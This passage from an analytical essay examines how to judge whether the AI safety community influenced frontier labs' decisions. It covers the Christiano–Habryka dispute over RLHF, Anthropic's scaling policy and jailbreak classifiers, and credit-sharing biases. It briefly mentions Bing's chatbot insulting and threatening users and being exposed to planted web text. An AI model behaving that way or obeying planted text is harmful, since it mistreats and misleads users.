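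She also needs to measure worry accurately. Suppose ties have no effect on support for the policy, but her survey puts one employee in five in the wrong category. Among employees with ties, it records 68 as worried, of whom 64 really are, and about 66% of the 68 support the policy. Among those without ties, it records 32 as worried, of whom only 16 really are, and 40% of the 32 support the policy. So among people recorded as worried, support is still 26 points higher for those with ties. Errors of this size seem quite likely, because worry about AI risk is hard to reduce to a survey answer.

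### A placebo test

Medical researchers ran into this problem with data from the Framingham Heart Study. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reconstructed the social ties of more than 12,000 people over 32 years and argued that both obesity and quitting smoking spread from person to person. *Common sense*, an article on research into folk medicine, recounts the dispute that followed over whether the data showed causation or only association.

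In 2008, Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher tested this kind of method on acne, height and headaches, which friends could hardly pass on to each other, and apparently found contagion in all three. Having a tall friend doesn't make anybody grow, so a method that detects contagion of height must be picking up something else, such as similar people becoming friends. It could be doing the same with obesity. Readers can miss the point of such a test, as when *A Review of Advancement on Influencing Factors of Acne* cites the acne result in its discussion of the social causes of acne.

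Someone studying a lab could easily copy the test. Alongside support for outside testing, the survey would ask about things that outside friends can't have changed because they happened before the friendships began, such as what an employee studied at university or whether he had signed an open letter about AI risk before he met anyone in the community. If having outside friends predicts having signed a letter years earlier almost as strongly as it predicts support for testing today, selection probably explains most of the link with support for testing too.

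The placebo has to be something that similar people would share. Blood type would be useless because people don't choose friends by it, so the method would pass even if it couldn't distinguish similarity from influence. If the test fails, the friends may still have had an effect, but the survey can't be used to show it.

### Forced and random moves

The Nobel-winning economist Robert Solow said that the location of his office had a major influence on his career. It was close to Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him from statistics towards economics. His account is good testimony because he had no obvious reason to invent it, but he may already have been moving towards economics when he took the office. To separate the effect of an office from people's reasons for choosing it, researchers need cases where someone else assigned the offices.

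Catalini (2017), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used 39,527 publications to trace collaboration among laboratories at the Jussieu campus in Paris. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, laboratories there had to move in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248 pairs.

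Catalini compared each pair of laboratories before and after a move, and subtracted the change over the same years among pairs whose situation had stayed the same. This controls for any fixed reason why two laboratories might work together. Sharing a building raised a pair's chance of publishing together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points, a large increase given that only 0.4% of all pairs did so in a typical year. Catalini describes it as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely.

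The timing supports a causal reading. Collaboration didn't rise until at least two years after the move, but it should have been rising beforehand if influential laboratories had arranged to move next to their favourite partners. Separating laboratories had no significant effect on whether they collaborated, which suggests that proximity mainly helps people to find each other. But the literature that separated laboratories cited gradually became less similar, so contact seems to have affected what they read.

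Sharing a building mostly affected laboratories that had worked on dissimilar subjects. It made no significant difference for those with similar publications, probably because they already met at conferences and read the same journals. Many safety researchers at AI labs already read the same forums as their outside friends, so a shared office might add little. It might matter more for an outsider and a lab's sales or product staff.

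Randomised experiments give even cleaner evidence. Catalini cites one by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned scientists to the same room for a 90-minute session and found a 75% increase in the probability that they would apply for a grant together. By contrast, Microsoft moved 1,200 engineers to cut the travel time between them and encourage conversation. Its expectations about who would benefit may have shaped the new layout, so any later collaboration would be harder to interpret.

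A comparable event at a frontier lab would be a burst pipe that forced the release team to share a floor with a safety nonprofit for a year. A lab could also create one by randomly choosing which teams meet a visiting outside researcher. An investigator would then check whether the chosen teams' later test plans were more likely than the other teams' to include something the visitor had argued for.

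The small number of teams would be a serious obstacle. Even at Jussieu, an increase of 1.5 percentage points across 383 pairs means only about six more pairs publishing together each year. The same effect among twenty teams would change the expected outcome for less than one team a year. A joint paper is also much easier to bring about than a change in release policy, which may depend on three or four executives whose offices are not randomly assigned.

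### Who counts as outside

Labs can turn outsiders into insiders by hiring people from the safety community. Karnofsky's career shows how difficult it can be to classify one person as an insider or an outsider.

| Period | Position | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Runs Open Philanthropy; sits on OpenAI's board | Marries Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic |
| 2023 | Works with METR to develop and pitch scaling policies | Husband of Anthropic's president |
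| 2024 | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment | Begins advising on the RSP about a year after its adoption |
| From January 2025 | Anthropic employee | Works mainly on the RSP |

Holden Karnofsky's family tie to Anthropic's leadership is well documented. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "quietly hired" Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. A company spokesperson confirmed the hire, which Anthropic had not announced. *Holden Karnofsky*, a wiki article and so a weaker source, dates the wedding to August 2017 and says that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates. Karnofsky has also disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

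Whether he was an outsider in 2023 depends on who counts as an insider. If only employees count, he was an outsider until January 2025. If regular advisers also count, he became an insider around the autumn of 2024. If the leadership's close family count, he was never an outsider to Anthropic. If the test is formal power, he was an outsider, though a very unusual one, because his spouse's shares gave him a stake in the company but no right to direct its managers.

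The marriage is enough to show that he had access, without a record of a meeting. It doesn't show that he persuaded anyone, or in which direction ideas travelled. He could have brought METR's thinking to Anthropic, or he could have learned from Anthropic's leaders what a lab would accept and helped METR design a policy around it. Conversations at home leave no minutes to check. A co-authorship map would probably not show this tie, though a map of former employers would show his link to OpenAI.

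Karnofsky's position also makes some other evidence less independent than it may look. While at Carnegie, he wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as the RSP, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A reader could have taken this as independent support for the policy from a think-tank scholar, but he had helped to pitch the idea and was probably already advising Anthropic for part of that time. Open Philanthropy was also one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk, so many people who might have praised or criticised the policy had received its money.

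An investigator can record each person's position at the date of the decision, not their current job, and run the analysis twice, counting anyone whose status is unclear first as an outsider and then as an insider. The result will often change, because people who have worked on both sides tend to be the ones who connect them. For Anthropic's adoption of its RSP in 2023, the claim of outside influence doesn't depend on counting Karnofsky as an outsider, since the company credited Christiano and ARC Evals.

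## Reasoning about what labs would have done anyway

A lab makes each decision once, so an investigator can't observe what it would have done without the outside influence and has to infer it. People who agree on every recorded fact can still infer different answers. A good example is a 2023 argument over whether AI safety researchers had sped up the AI race by developing RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT.

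### Never, later, or in another form

In the invented case, the foundation claims that the essay led the lab to adopt thirty days of outside testing. Without the essay, the lab might have:

- never adopted outside testing
- adopted it the following June, when a large customer asked for it
- adopted something else in November, such as thirty days of testing by its own staff

The foundation's share of the credit depends on what the lab would have done without it. If the lab would never have acted, the foundation can claim every day of outside testing from November onwards. If the lab would have acted in June, the foundation can claim seven months, which might cover two model releases. If the lab would have used its own staff, the foundation can claim only the difference between outside and inside testers, which could be trivial or could be the whole point of the policy.

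We can safely conclude that outside influence didn't matter only if the lab would have done the same thing at about the same time without it. People who say that a lab "would have done it anyway" often draw this conclusion, but they usually mean that the lab would have acted later or done something similar.

The investigator also has to decide which influence to imagine was absent. Without the essay, the researcher could still have made her case over lunch. Without the researcher, a colleague might have written much the same essay. Without the whole AI safety community, the lab might also have been missing half its safety team. So the lab could have made the same decision without the essay but not without the community.

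### Overdetermination and simultaneous discovery

If the essay and the customer's demand were each enough to bring about the testing period in November, the decision was overdetermined. The lab would still have adopted the policy if one of them had been absent, but not if both had been.

There is a historical record of how often someone else was about to make the same invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologists argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the parts needed to make it.

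Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He had studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber, and he thought simultaneous discovery was the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because the other people working on them stopped when they heard the news. He also counted at least 32 simultaneous discoveries involving the physicist Lord Kelvin. Other people could have replaced Kelvin on each one, but replacing him on all of them would have taken many people, so science would have lost much more without Kelvin than without any one of his discoveries.

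This record is weaker support for "someone else would have done it" than it seems. A list of duplicated discoveries leaves out the ones nobody duplicated, so it can't show how often discoveries are duplicated. Merton's idea about people who quietly stopped work is plausible but very hard to refute. The delays could also be long. Darwin had his theory about twenty years before Wallace wrote to him in 1858, and even a delay of twenty months is long in AI.

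The record also covers facts and devices, which anyone could discover. A training technique is similar, because it works equally well for whoever thinks of it. A rival lab would not eventually discover a promise to stop training under certain conditions in the same way, so Merton's argument applies much better to RLHF than to responsible scaling policies.

### Who gets the blame for RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the original model so that it gives answers the reward model scores highly.

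In an October 2023 podcast interview titled *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel introduced his guest as the person who led the invention of RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano's own account includes more people. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and Ryan Lowe eventually led the work to put the results into products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

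He was an employee at the time, so this isn't strictly outside influence. But his reasons came from the safety community, and he hoped RLHF would be a first step towards supervising much more capable systems. Critics within that community blame the community itself because they think RLHF turned an awkward research model into a hugely popular product and set off a race among technology companies.

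In an early 2023 post defending the work, Christiano argued that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially because imitation learning (training a model to copy good examples) worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, he argued, it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would develop it. In a footnote added much later, he offered what he called wild guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

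Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum central to the AI safety community, disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and started a contest between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

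Habryka also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. He recalled them saying that the work was worth doing because probably nobody else would do it, and now they were saying it was harmless because others would have done it anyway. Another critic similarly argued that if RLHF was inevitable, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if it wasn't, they had done harm.

Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. He had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, but he wanted it early so that researchers could start on the next problem. His position is consistent if someone else would have developed RLHF after 2017 but before it had much commercial value. His work would then have put safety research several years ahead while adding almost nothing to the AI race. But if other developers would only have been ready in 2024, his early start also gave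 companies a usable product sooner. The dispute therefore depends on who else was close to having RLHF in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

When Christiano asked how much was being invested in AI in total, Habryka guessed $200 to $500 billion for 2023, counting what large companies such as Google spent internally. An extra $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5% on that total. Christiano hadn't realised Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept the figure.

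He then guessed that a 2 to 5% increase in total investment would bring powerful AI one to two weeks earlier, or less than a week earlier if the increase lasted only one year. A rough check gives similar numbers. If progress were exactly proportional to spending, 2 to 5% more spending for a year would add 2 to 5% of a year's progress, or about one to two and a half weeks. But labs can't hire twice as many good researchers with twice the money, so returns diminish and the real gain is smaller.

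| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment from ChatGPT | Accepted $10 billion as plausible | About $10 billion |
| How much earlier powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, since other training would have worked about as well | At least half |

Habryka estimated a longer time because he thought this money was aimed more directly at powerful AI than most AI spending, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. That turns one to two weeks into three to ten. He added some time for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and for the further investment it might attract. He called his result "not enormously far away" from Christiano's, though it is several times larger.

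They nearly agreed on the money but differed by a factor of about five on the weeks. The quarrel had started over the investment figure, but most of the remaining disagreement was about how to convert money into time and how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Neither man had data on the conversion. Their numbers were useful mainly for showing where they disagreed.

All of these estimates also count the $10 billion as money that would not otherwise have been invested. Christiano preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought the public would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4, which came on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have raised it by the same amount 104 days later, ChatGPT added about $2.8 billion.

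This argument works for OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, but less well for RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4. Without RLHF, GPT-4 would have been less polished, and the public might have taken longer to notice it.

### Can separate causes add up to more than the total?

Christiano also argued that Habryka gave ChatGPT too much credit. AI investment depended on many things, he wrote, including the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If each of them got that much credit, the shares of the variation they explained would add up to far more than 100%.

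Habryka tried to show that his figure of $10 billion was consistent with total investment. He assumed that investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. That half comes to $50 to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20% of it. He thought this was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano then pointed out, in Habryka's favour, that this was the wrong sum. Independent causes partly cancel, because some push investment up while others push it down, so their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up instead. If investment typically ends up $100 billion above or below what people expected, a hundred independent causes, each worth $10 billion in one direction or the other, would produce that swing, because 100 × 10² = 100². Each cause then accounts for 1% of the variance,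 although it moves investment by a tenth of the typical swing. Adding up is still a good check on anyone who credits a long list of causes with $50 billion each, but it doesn't rule out $10 billion for ChatGPT.

The check also fails when an outcome depends on two causes together. If either the transformer or an enormous amount of computing power had been missing, there would have been no ChatGPT and no extra $10 billion. Each is therefore responsible for the full $10 billion, and the two claims can add up to $20 billion without either being wrong.

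### The evidence about RLHF

Both men cited other labs' behaviour. Habryka argued that no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which he said shouldn't count because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years. This slightly helps his case, since competitors had longer to copy the method and still didn't.

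DeepMind had used RLHF for Sparrow, a research chatbot it described in September 2022. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the first paper with Christiano in 2017, and Irving was one of Sparrow's authors, so DeepMind isn't an independent case either. Habryka had asked for RLHF teams whose work did not descend from Christiano's, and nobody in the exchange named one.

The lack of independent teams is only modest evidence, because Christiano's account predicts it too. If RLHF had little commercial value before ChatGPT, few companies would have worked on it. An investigator might put the chance of finding no independent team by late 2022 at 60% if others were going to develop RLHF soon, and 90% if they weren't. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5 in Habryka's favour.

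Christiano thought John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose team built ChatGPT, would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives of his own and would have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

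They also compared two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained 002 without reinforcement learning, by showing it the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained 003 with full RLHF. Christiano said that the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. The comparison is less clean than it looks, for three reasons that came up in the discussion:

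- OpenAI said that it might have trained different models on different data, so RLHF may not explain all of the improvement.
- Tests on ordinary tasks don't show how a model copes with people who are trying to make it misbehave, which matters a lot to a company worried about its reputation.
- Training on the answers that people rated highest is already a simple way of learning from human feedback, and some people would call that RLHF as well.

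How the last of these defines "RLHF" matters most. If the term includes what OpenAI did to 002, the comparison has no model without RLHF, so nobody can use it to work out what a world without RLHF would look like.

Habryka's other evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Relying on another commenter's guess, he treated it as an example of the next best technology after RLHF and called it "economically unviable". But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. One participant thought Microsoft had done a poor job, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. It also searched the web, so users could plant text for it to find. Microsoft kept the product available by limiting the length of conversations, the kind of crude fix Christiano expected companies to fall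 back on.

Habryka raised his estimate by half because of ChatGPT's growth, after UBS analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. This growth is good evidence that ChatGPT had a large effect, but it would look the same whether it was caused by RLHF, the chat format or free access.

### What has come out since

Schulman and Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team, supported part of Christiano's account. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Schulman said that ChatGPT didn't differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to reach and use. Leike said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. But OpenAI had already used human feedback on its earlier models, so these remarks show that the chat format mattered, but not what a product without human feedback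 would have been like.

Schulman came closer to answering that in May 2024, when Patel asked him whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools. He didn't think a single round of training on human-written examples would have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to match such examples perfectly. He thought several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers, could have got "pretty close", though this would have been "non-trivial". He also confirmed that he and his team had turned to language models after GPT-3.

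Schulman's testimony supports Christiano's view that a substitute existed and that Schulman was already moving towards language models. It also supports Habryka's view that the easiest substitute would have been noticeably worse. Schulman said the better one would look "a bit more like RL", so it would have been RLHF in a slightly different form. His testimony is fairly credible because he has spent his career on reinforcement learning and has no obvious reason to play down its importance.

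An experiment from May 2023 gives more support to simple imitation. Researchers at Meta trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. However, LIMA started from a different underlying model, and good answers to ordinary questions don't show that it would have held up with a hundred million users, some of them trying to make it give embarrassing answers.

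Even without the safety community's work on RLHF, the evidence makes it very likely that a product like ChatGPT would have appeared, though plausibly some months later or in a somewhat cruder form. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the delay would have been one month or six. These estimates are for the effect of the technique as a whole. Christiano was one of several people who developed it, so the effect of removing only him could be far smaller.

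### Comparing labs with strong and weak ties

To judge what a lab would have done without the community's influence, an investigator can look at a lab that had less of it. If labs with strong ties to the community adopt a safety practice and labs with weak ties don't, the ties may be the reason.

The first problem is the small number of labs. Suppose three of nine labs have strong ties, and exactly those three adopt the practice. There are 84 ways to choose three labs out of nine, so a random choice of three would match only about 1% of the time. With five labs, two of which have strong ties, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. These figures assume that each lab decides independently, but labs watch each other closely.

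Selection is a bigger problem because the three Western labs with the strongest ties to the community, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also among the richest and most advanced. They might adopt a practice because their models are the first to need it. Homophily is also a problem, since founders who already worried about AI sought out the community. And if a lab with weak ties copies one with strong ties, the difference between them disappears, so the community seems to have had no effect even though its influence has spread further.

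An exchange on an effective altruism forum about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, shows how quickly these problems arise. A sceptic doubted that the AI safety community had made much difference, arguing that customers don't want a black box and companies would have paid for the research anyway. Another participant replied that interpretability tools could already detect some misbehaving models, which didn't address the sceptic's argument. A third had to explain that the sceptic was asking whether the community had made the field start earlier or grow faster.

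The second participant then compared recent citations of each lab's interpretability papers with an outside rating of its safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of the rest. He called the search behind his figures crude and said it undercounted Anthropic's papers.

The pattern is some evidence against the sceptic. If customer demand alone explained the research, Meta and xAI should be doing much more of it, since they also sell AI products and can afford researchers. But an obvious source of Anthropic's lead is Chris Olah, who co-founded the company after more or less starting the modern form of the field. To credit the community, an investigator would need to know how much it influenced Olah's interest. If he would have pursued the research anyway, his choice of where to work explains Anthropic's lead better than the community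 does.

The community could also have made the field grow earlier without making it permanently larger. Suppose the number of interpretability researchers doubles every two years and the community gave the field a two-year head start. While it keeps growing, the field is twice as large as it would have been. But if it stops growing at a few thousand people because every lab has as many as it can use, it would have reached that size two years later without the head start, and the difference disappears. The head start might still have mattered a great deal if it produced findings in time to affect the design of dangerous models.

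### Would Anthropic's safeguards have been weaker without its policy?

Karnofsky made a more specific claim in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy (RSP). He believes the company's models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) better than they would have "in the absence of something very much like the RSP". He limits this claim to a few dangerous uses, mainly helping novices make chemical and biological weapons.

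By his account, the policy's level 3 standard led researchers to develop classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep their cost down, deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and persuade partners who also sold the models to run the same checks. These teams had other priorities, but the policy gave them a common goal that the company's leaders had publicly backed.

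Anthropic made the same claim when it announced the revised policy. Both statements come from people with an interest in the policy's success, but Karnofsky admitted he isn't sure the goal deserved all the effort it got. He also said that the policy's effect on security was mixed, and that its level 4 requirements didn't create the same urgency because they seemed out of reach.

An investigator could start with what competitors did. If a lab with models of similar ability and no comparable policy made them equally hard to jailbreak on the same subjects at about the same time, Anthropic probably didn't need its policy to do so. Anthropic reports that some other companies have built similar classifiers against bioweapons, and it counts this as a success of the policy because it hoped others would follow. But these classifiers also suggest that a lab can build such defences without Anthropic's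 policy. The dates of the companies' internal plans would help show whether they were copying Anthropic or responding to the same danger. Most leading competitors also have policies of their own, so they aren't a clean comparison.

Comparing Anthropic's safeguards across subjects might be more useful. The policy covered some dangerous subjects, such as bioweapons, but not others, such as fraud. If the policy made the difference, resistance to jailbreaks should have risen sharply on the covered subjects as the May 2025 deadline approached, and much less on the others. The same tests on a competitor's models would show how much of the gap comes from bioweapons being more frightening than fraud. An outsider could run these tests on old versions of the models, as long as the companies keep them available with their original safeguards.

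Anthropic's internal records would be the best evidence. An investigator would look for plans from before September 2023 that included strong classifiers, requests to weaken the classifiers that managers refused because of the policy, and a release that the company delayed until the classifiers were ready. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 report on the level 3 safeguards that its robustness standard has more than one reasonable interpretation. So the investigator should also check whether the company chose its interpretation before or after it knew what its classifiers could do. If it chose afterwards, meeting the standard is poor evidence that the company did the work because of the standard.

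The policy may also have distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, gives this distortion, which Karnofsky complained of, as one reason for the 2026 revision. Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards without being certain that its models needed them, so the policy could have improved the company's conduct at level 3 while distorting its judgement about level 4.

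The revision allows one more test, because it removed the implied threat of a pause but kept public goals. Karnofsky thinks most of the policy's force came from everybody in the company knowing the goal, not from the threat. If he is right, progress on safeguards should continue at a similar rate. If progress slows while competitors keep improving, the threat probably mattered more than he thought.

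The phrase "something very much like the RSP" is vague, though, which makes Karnofsky's claim harder to prove wrong. A firm order from the chief executive, or a law with a similar requirement, might count. Even if the claim passed a test, that would not show that people outside the company deserve the credit, because they would also have to have caused the policy. If an investigator puts the chance that the policy was necessary for the safeguards at 70%, and the chance that the policy would not have existed without outsiders at 50%, then the chance that the outsiders were necessary for the safeguards is only 35%.

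### Dividing the credit

An investigator who knew what would have happened in every alternative world would still have to decide how to divide the credit. The usual method, the removal counterfactual, is to ask what would have happened without one person and credit her with the difference, but this gives strange results when two people are involved.

Suppose two advocates ask the invented lab for outside testing, and either one would have been enough to persuade it. If only one had asked, the lab would still have adopted the policy, so neither gets any credit. Now suppose the lab would have listened only if both had asked. If only one had asked, the lab would not have adopted the policy, so each gets 100% of the credit. The total credit is zero in the first case and 200% in the second, although the lab made the same decision. Egocentric bias, the tendency to overestimate one's own share of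 a joint result, can also push the total above 100%, but in the second case this happens even when both advocates are honest and right.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another method in 1953. It credits each advocate with the change that would happen when she arrives if the advocates arrived one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. With two advocates, there are two possible orders. If either advocate could change the lab's decision alone, the first to arrive gets all the credit. If the change takes both, the second does. Each advocate arrives first in one order and second in the other, so each averages half the credit in both cases.

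| | Either advocate is enough | The lab needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, for each advocate | 0% | 100% |
| Removal, in total | 0% | 200% |
| Shapley value, for each advocate | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley value, in total | 100% | 100% |

Shapley values add up to the whole, so they are a fair way to share praise or blame among people who all took part, but they are a worse guide to what anyone should do next. A donor deciding whether to fund an advocate needs the removal counterfactual instead. If either of two advocates could persuade the lab alone and one is already certain to do so, funding the other adds nothing, even though the second advocate's Shapley value is 50%. If it takes both to persuade the lab, withdrawing funding from one loses the entire policy, so 50% greatly understates that advocate's effect.

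The shares also depend on who is counted. The lab's chief executive has to agree, so she could count as a third contributor. If the lab needs her and at least one of the advocates, her Shapley value is two thirds, and each advocate's falls from one half to one sixth. If it needs all three, each gets one third. A foundation that leaves out the chief executive will therefore give its researcher too much credit.

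For RLHF, the list of contributors might include Christiano, Amodei, Irving, Schulman and the people who built GPT-3. Counting the GPT-3 builders as one, these five contributors give 32 possible combinations of who took part, including none of them. We know the outcome of only one combination, and an investigator would have to guess the other 31.

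## Biases in the community's accounts of its own impact

For most lab decisions, nobody works out how much credit each party deserves. The public hears from people who took part, or from the organisations that employ and fund them. Because they choose which attempts to mention and how much of the result to claim, their accounts can mislead even when every sentence is true.

### Ten successes out of forty

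Accounts of the community's impact can suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that succeeded or are remembered. Suppose people in the AI safety community make 40 proposals to labs, and the labs adopt 10 of them, all for their own reasons. The people behind those 10 can each say that they suggested something and the lab did it. Someone who collects only these stories would find a success rate of 100%, although the real rate was 25% and the proposers had no influence.

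Selective retelling can distort the record even when people report some failures. Suppose 10 attempts to influence a lab succeed and 30 fail. If people retell nine in ten successes but only one in ten failures, the record will contain nine successes and three failures, which suggests a 75% success rate when the true rate is 25%.

Chance also produces some impressive track records. If labs adopt a quarter of all proposals regardless of outside influence, a group that makes three proposals has a 1 in 64 chance of seeing all three adopted. Among 200 such groups, about three will have a perfect record to show their donors, and they will probably believe that their influence explains it.

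Real influence would hardly change the picture. If outsiders had caused two extra adoptions, the record would show 12 successes out of 12 instead of 10 out of 10. The missing information is about the failures, and some kinds are especially easy to lose:

- Abandoned proposals. A start-up recruited engineers at the community's conferences and planned to give OpenAI's safety researchers cheap computing power, according to someone who spoke to one of its chief executives. The project seems to have failed. The story survives in a footnote to an essay attacking Anthropic.
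- Ideas that labs ignored. In 2023 some policy specialists travelled to argue against responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and others organised a petition for an international treaty. Histories of how labs came to adopt RSPs tend to feature the people who proposed them.
- People who left the field. A researcher who spent four years trying to persuade a lab, failed and went into banking is unlikely to write a retrospective, and no one is likely to interview her. Even *Big Picture AI Safety* favoured people whose careers in the field had lasted, because seniority was one of its criteria.

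Memory is selective in the same way. In 2026 a former journalist published a retrospective on a 2015 conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the AI safety community came from that movement. At the time, he thought the talk of AI risk was a distraction from helping the poor. He now works for Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and says he was badly wrong. He remembers meeting Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of Anthropic's models, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He writes that all of them made a heavy personal bet on AI that paid off.

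He admits he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. The ones he does remember became prominent, so their cases can't show how often such a bet succeeds. He also notes that two of the three hadn't yet moved to AI safety full-time in 2015.

### Why honest people claim too much

Even with a complete list of attempts, each participant would probably claim too large a share of the credit. The psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly showed this tendency in 1979 by asking married people how much of various household jobs they did. *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017), a review of research on the subject, gives the average total for a couple as 103%. The excess was small, but husbands and wives also overestimated their part in starting arguments and making a mess, which vanity can't explain. They remembered their own actions, good and bad, better than their partner's.

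Egocentric bias makes people overestimate their own part in an outcome, whether good or bad, while self-serving bias makes them claim successes and disown failures. Some members of the AI safety community claim that it made labs safer, and others claim that it started the AI race. Self-serving bias would explain only the first claim, but egocentric bias could explain both.

Larger groups overclaim more. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016) reasoned in *Many hands make overlooked work* that people in bigger groups have more of other people's work to overlook, and tested this in two field studies and two experiments. The table gives the average totals that Schroeder reports.

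| Group | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of psychology articles, judging only their own work | 205% (three authors) | 261% (six authors) |
| Museum visitors squeezing a handgrip | 104% (three people) | 114% (six people) |
| Online panellists recalling a past group | 141% | 171% |

The figures for the authors include estimates of what first authors would have claimed. An earlier analysis of the same survey gave an average of 140%, so the totals above 200% need some caution. In the other field study, the claims of MBA students in groups of eight or more added up to over 140%.

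The handgrip experiment is the most convincing. The researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a grip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in one minute, then estimated their percentage of the team's total. Because assignment was random, team size must have caused the difference in estimates. Few people take pride in squeezing a handgrip, so the visitors had little reason to boast. Members of six-person teams who rated only themselves, without first rating their team-mates, claimed a combined 123% of the total.

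The 1,962 online panellists recalled real groups from their past, which is closer to what a campaigner does when she looks back on a policy. Those who recalled a large group and rated only themselves gave answers that implied a total of almost 236%. But that total assumes that the other members, who presumably weren't there to answer, would have claimed as much.

The same mechanism seems likely to affect nonprofits' accounts of their influence on labs. Staff at a nonprofit know every draft and phone call of their own campaign, but they see little of what the lab's lawyers or customers were doing that month. They also resemble what Schroeder calls indirect contributors, such as managers and coaches, who help a group without doing the work directly. In one experiment, three people who did the work claimed a combined total of about 110% of the credit, while two people who did the work and a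 manager claimed a combined 120%.

Everyone in the handgrip teams squeezed the grip, so the experiments measure how people divide credit for a result they all contributed to. A nonprofit may have contributed nothing to a lab's decision, so the numbers can't be used to correct nonprofits' claims, for instance by cutting every claimed share by a fifth. In an organisation, colleagues can also object to a draft, which might reduce overclaiming, while the need to impress donors might increase it.

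Some related errors concern influence that may not exist. In experiments from the 1970s, people overrated their chances with a lottery ticket because they had picked it themselves. Scholars of international politics have also noticed that governments tend to see a foreign country's move as a response to their own actions when that country had other reasons. A campaigner who publishes an open letter in March and sees a lab change its policy in May could similarly credit the letter for a change the lab made for other reasons.

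People who overclaim are mostly sincere. Medical Xpress (2016) quotes Schroeder as saying that people were surprised by the extent of overclaiming and "think their reporting is accurate". So establishing that the writer of an impact report is honest does little to show that the report is accurate.

### Impact reports and the people who write them

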